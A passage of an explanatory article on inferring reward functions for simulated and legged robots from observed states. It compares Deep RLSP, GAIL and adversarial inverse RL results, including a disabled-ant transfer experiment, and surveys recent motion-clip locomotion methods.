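Lindner and colleagues therefore scored the same policies again in a version where a fall brings a penalty but doesn't end the episode. Deep RLSP scored 1,850, while GAIL's score stayed at 990. The new score better measures whether the hopper had learned to move forwards, but it penalises falling less, and the Deep RLSP hopper tended strongly to fall forwards. Neither score is a good measure of hopping without falling over.

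Comparing the two scores shows how easily a benchmark can reward inaction. The GAIL hopper was not trained on the bonus. It stood still because it failed to imitate, and the scoring rule happened to reward standing still. Someone who looked only at the first score would have concluded that GAIL had learned the task much better.

### Balancing and jumping

A programmer could reward running directly. To test skills that are harder to put into a reward, Lindner and colleagues used an algorithm that discovers distinct skills without being given a task, and kept the two that were not forms of running. In one, the cheetah moves slowly forwards while balancing on its front leg, and in the other it makes big leaps.

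From a single balancing state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on one leg and move slowly forwards in small jumps. The robot sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back, and Lindner and colleagues add that its head sometimes touched the ground. They suspect that the short simulations caused these problems, since a policy can match half a second of balancing and still topple later. GAIL balanced on the front leg and head with one example but hardly moved forwards, and it didn't balance at all with 10 or 50 examples.

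The leaps were harder to learn. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to hop erratically. With ten states the jumps were slightly bigger, and with fifty they were fairly close to the original. Lindner and colleagues suggest that velocities explain why the leaps were harder. When a cheetah is upside down on one leg and its joints are barely moving, it is probably balancing there on purpose, because it would be moving faster in the middle of a flip. A cheetah in the air at high speed, however, could be in the middle of many different jumps.

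This fits the earlier calculation about the upright pole. A balanced pose is strong evidence because nearly every way of acting would have upset the balance. A mid-air pose is weaker evidence about the jump as a whole because the cheetah passes through it whether it lands well or badly.

AverageFeatures and Waypoints produced nothing resembling either skill, so simulating the past clearly helped here. But the evidence is visual, because balancing has no true reward to score against and the one numerical comparison that Lindner and colleagues tried was inconclusive. They measured how quickly a classifier learned to distinguish the copy from the original, and this measure failed to identify even the policies that looked obviously wrong.

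### Optimising the inferred reward harder

Deep RLSP trained the balancing and jumping policies while learning the reward, with a limited number of SAC steps for each reward update. When Lindner and colleagues instead fully optimised the final reward, the results were significantly worse. The balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips, and the jumping cheetah jumped very erratically.

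The reward had been corrected only against weakly trained policies. If such a policy never learns to flip, the forward simulations contain no flips, so the gradient does not lower the reward for flipping. A stronger optimiser may then produce a policy that scores well by flipping. In preliminary experiments, training the policy for longer at each update reduced the problem, but this took too much computation to test properly.

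If full optimisation of the balancing reward leads to flips, then flipping probably scores higher under that reward than balancing does. In that case, the reward was inferred from the observed state but does not rate that state highest, and the policy resembled the original skill partly because its training stopped early. In the running tasks, the policies in the table were fully optimised and still ran. Overvaluing speed does little harm there because the true reward has no upper limit on speed.

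### What the experiments leave open about gravity

The physics makes it plausible that the cheetah moves because gravity prevents it from doing nothing, but Lindner and colleagues did not test this. They varied the task, the number of observed states and the method, and never changed gravity or what the no-op does.

Shah derives status quo bias from the assumption that the observed state is already optimised for what someone wants. That assumption can be made just as easily about a balancing cheetah as about a tidy room, so the bias does not depend on gravity either. Gravity matters later, when the robot has to choose an action that serves the preference.

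MuJoCo lets experimenters change gravity, so a direct test would be simple: train a new policy, with gravity switched off, on the reward inferred from a balancing state. Ignoring any springs in the joints, a motionless cheetah would then keep its pose with zero torque. If the cheetah acts because of gravity, the new policy should do almost nothing. If it still flips, it does so because the reward prefers some other state.

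The same test would give a different result for a running state. Without gravity, the cheetah would drift off the ground and keep its forward speed without effort, since nothing would slow it down. A reward for speed would therefore favour doing nothing, but a reward for the whole stride would not, because the legs would stop striding. Experimenters could also keep gravity and add a button that freezes the body in its current state. A robot that preferred the observed state would press the button as soon as it reached that state.

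### An ant that lost the use of two legs

Fu, Luo and Levine had earlier asked, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), whether a state-only reward would still work after a change to the robot's body. They used full demonstrations, including actions, instead of a single state. They wanted a reward that a robot could optimise again after its environment had changed.

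Their method trains a policy against a classifier, as GAIL does, but gives the classifier a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-f(s,a,s')}}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

$D$ is the probability that a step came from the expert, $g$ is the reward and $h$ is a potential. If $f$ could take any form, it would end up equal to $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ for the expert's policy, which is the short-sighted reward that explained Alice's behaviour in the vase room without any planning. Separating $g$ from $h$ lets $h$ account for the shaping, so that it need not be part of $g$. Fu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world with a state-only true reward and under a condition on which states can be reached from which others, $g$ recovers the reward and $h$ the value function, each up to a constant.

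They call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every possible dynamics. Their main result is that if the true reward is state-only and the condition holds, any state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour is disentangled. They also prove the converse, that a disentangled reward must be state-only.

Fu and colleagues count two states as linked whenever a single step from the same state could lead to either, even if both are possible results of the same action. Alice's coin and wet glue show why this isn't enough when outcomes are random. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose one Alice is indifferent to everything, while another gets 0.1 per step for heads, 0.05 for a coin in her hand and nothing for tails. With a fair coin, both toss it equally often. With a coin that always lands heads, only the second prefers tossing it. The main theorem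 holds in a deterministic world, which is close to how the simulated robots behave, and the stricter condition from Cao and colleagues covers worlds with random outcomes.

To test the idea, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called the ant to run forwards, and inferred a reward from its behaviour. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs, and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The altered ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

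| Method | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the inferred state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on an earlier method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL's old policy, transferred directly | −58.8 |

These are averages over five runs. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 41% as much as one trained on the true reward. None of the policies from the alternative methods moved forwards, including those from the same method with a reward that could depend on actions. The comparison with GAIL is a little unfair because its policy wasn't trained on the new body, but GAIL provides no reward that could be used to retrain it. Fu and colleagues point out that a perfectly trained GAIL classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, since it can't distinguish the policy from the expert.

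The restriction to states had a cost when nothing changed. On the half-cheetah, the version with an action-dependent reward scored 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811, and the state-only version scored 892. A designer who expects the body to stay the same may therefore do better with a reward that depends on actions. (These scores are not comparable with the 13,236 in the Deep RLSP experiments, where a different algorithm trained the expert.)

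The ant result is evidence that a state-only reward can specify what a body should achieve without prescribing how. A reward for forward speed applies equally well to a body with two legs or four. The result is weaker evidence of what could be inferred from a single state, because Fu and colleagues inferred their reward from whole demonstrations of running.

### Learning from motion clips

Recent work on legged robots also starts from recorded states, but it uses clips of motion instead of the single snapshot used by Deep RLSP. *APEX* (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because reinforcement learning for legged robots needs careful reward design, and a style of movement is hard to write down as reward terms. *APEX* learns from demonstrations but is designed to work without them after deployment. Motion capture and video are convenient demonstrations because they show how a body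 moved without requiring anyone to know the torques.

In many of these systems, the designer writes a reward for matching the clip rather than inferring one. *Kine2Go* (2026) is a dataset of motions for a four-legged robot, including a canter taken from 30 frames of a recorded dog. Its reward depends on how closely the robot's pose, joint angles, velocities and feet match a reference state for the same moment. Because the reference changes at every step, a robot that froze in the first pose would match it only briefly, so doing nothing would be a poor policy even if the robot could hold the pose.

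*Walk Like Dogs* (2025) explicitly separates movement from position. Its imitation reward covers height, speed, turning, tilt and the position of the feet relative to the body. Another term, with half the weight, covers the robot's position in the world and improves tracking at high speed. The parts of the imitation reward are multiplied together, which makes it hard for the robot to earn a high reward by standing still in a good posture. If four parts are 0.9 and the speed part is 0.1, the product is 0.07, whereas the average would be 0.74.

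Other systems do learn part of the reward. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish the robot's state transitions from those in 4.5 seconds of dog motion, and rewards the robot for transitions that look like the dog's. This requires no actions, only states. But the learned reward covers only the style of movement, so the designers add a task reward to direct where the robot goes. *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) also combines a learned style reward with a designed task reward, and adds a third set of terms to regularise the motion.

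A style reward of this kind trains a robot to resemble the clip, and it shouldn't be read as what the dog wanted. As with GAIL, once the robot moves exactly like the dog, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. The reward also might not suit a robot with two disabled legs.

Even when the dataset is small, as it sometimes is, it contains far more than one state. Imitation often requires hours of motion capture, but *PRIOR* (2026) extracts core gait cycles from a small set of human recordings and fits them to a humanoid robot. It uses the moments when the feet touch the ground to divide each recording into strictly repeating cycles. Each cycle records how the body returns to where it began, which Deep RLSP has to infer from a snapshot and a simulator. The designers then set the weights of the gait rewards by hand.

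Designers also penalise inaction directly. *VIP-Loco* (2026) rewards a robot for tracking a commanded speed and penalises it for colliding, stumbling and standing still. The penalty for standing still works because the designers already know they want the robot to walk.
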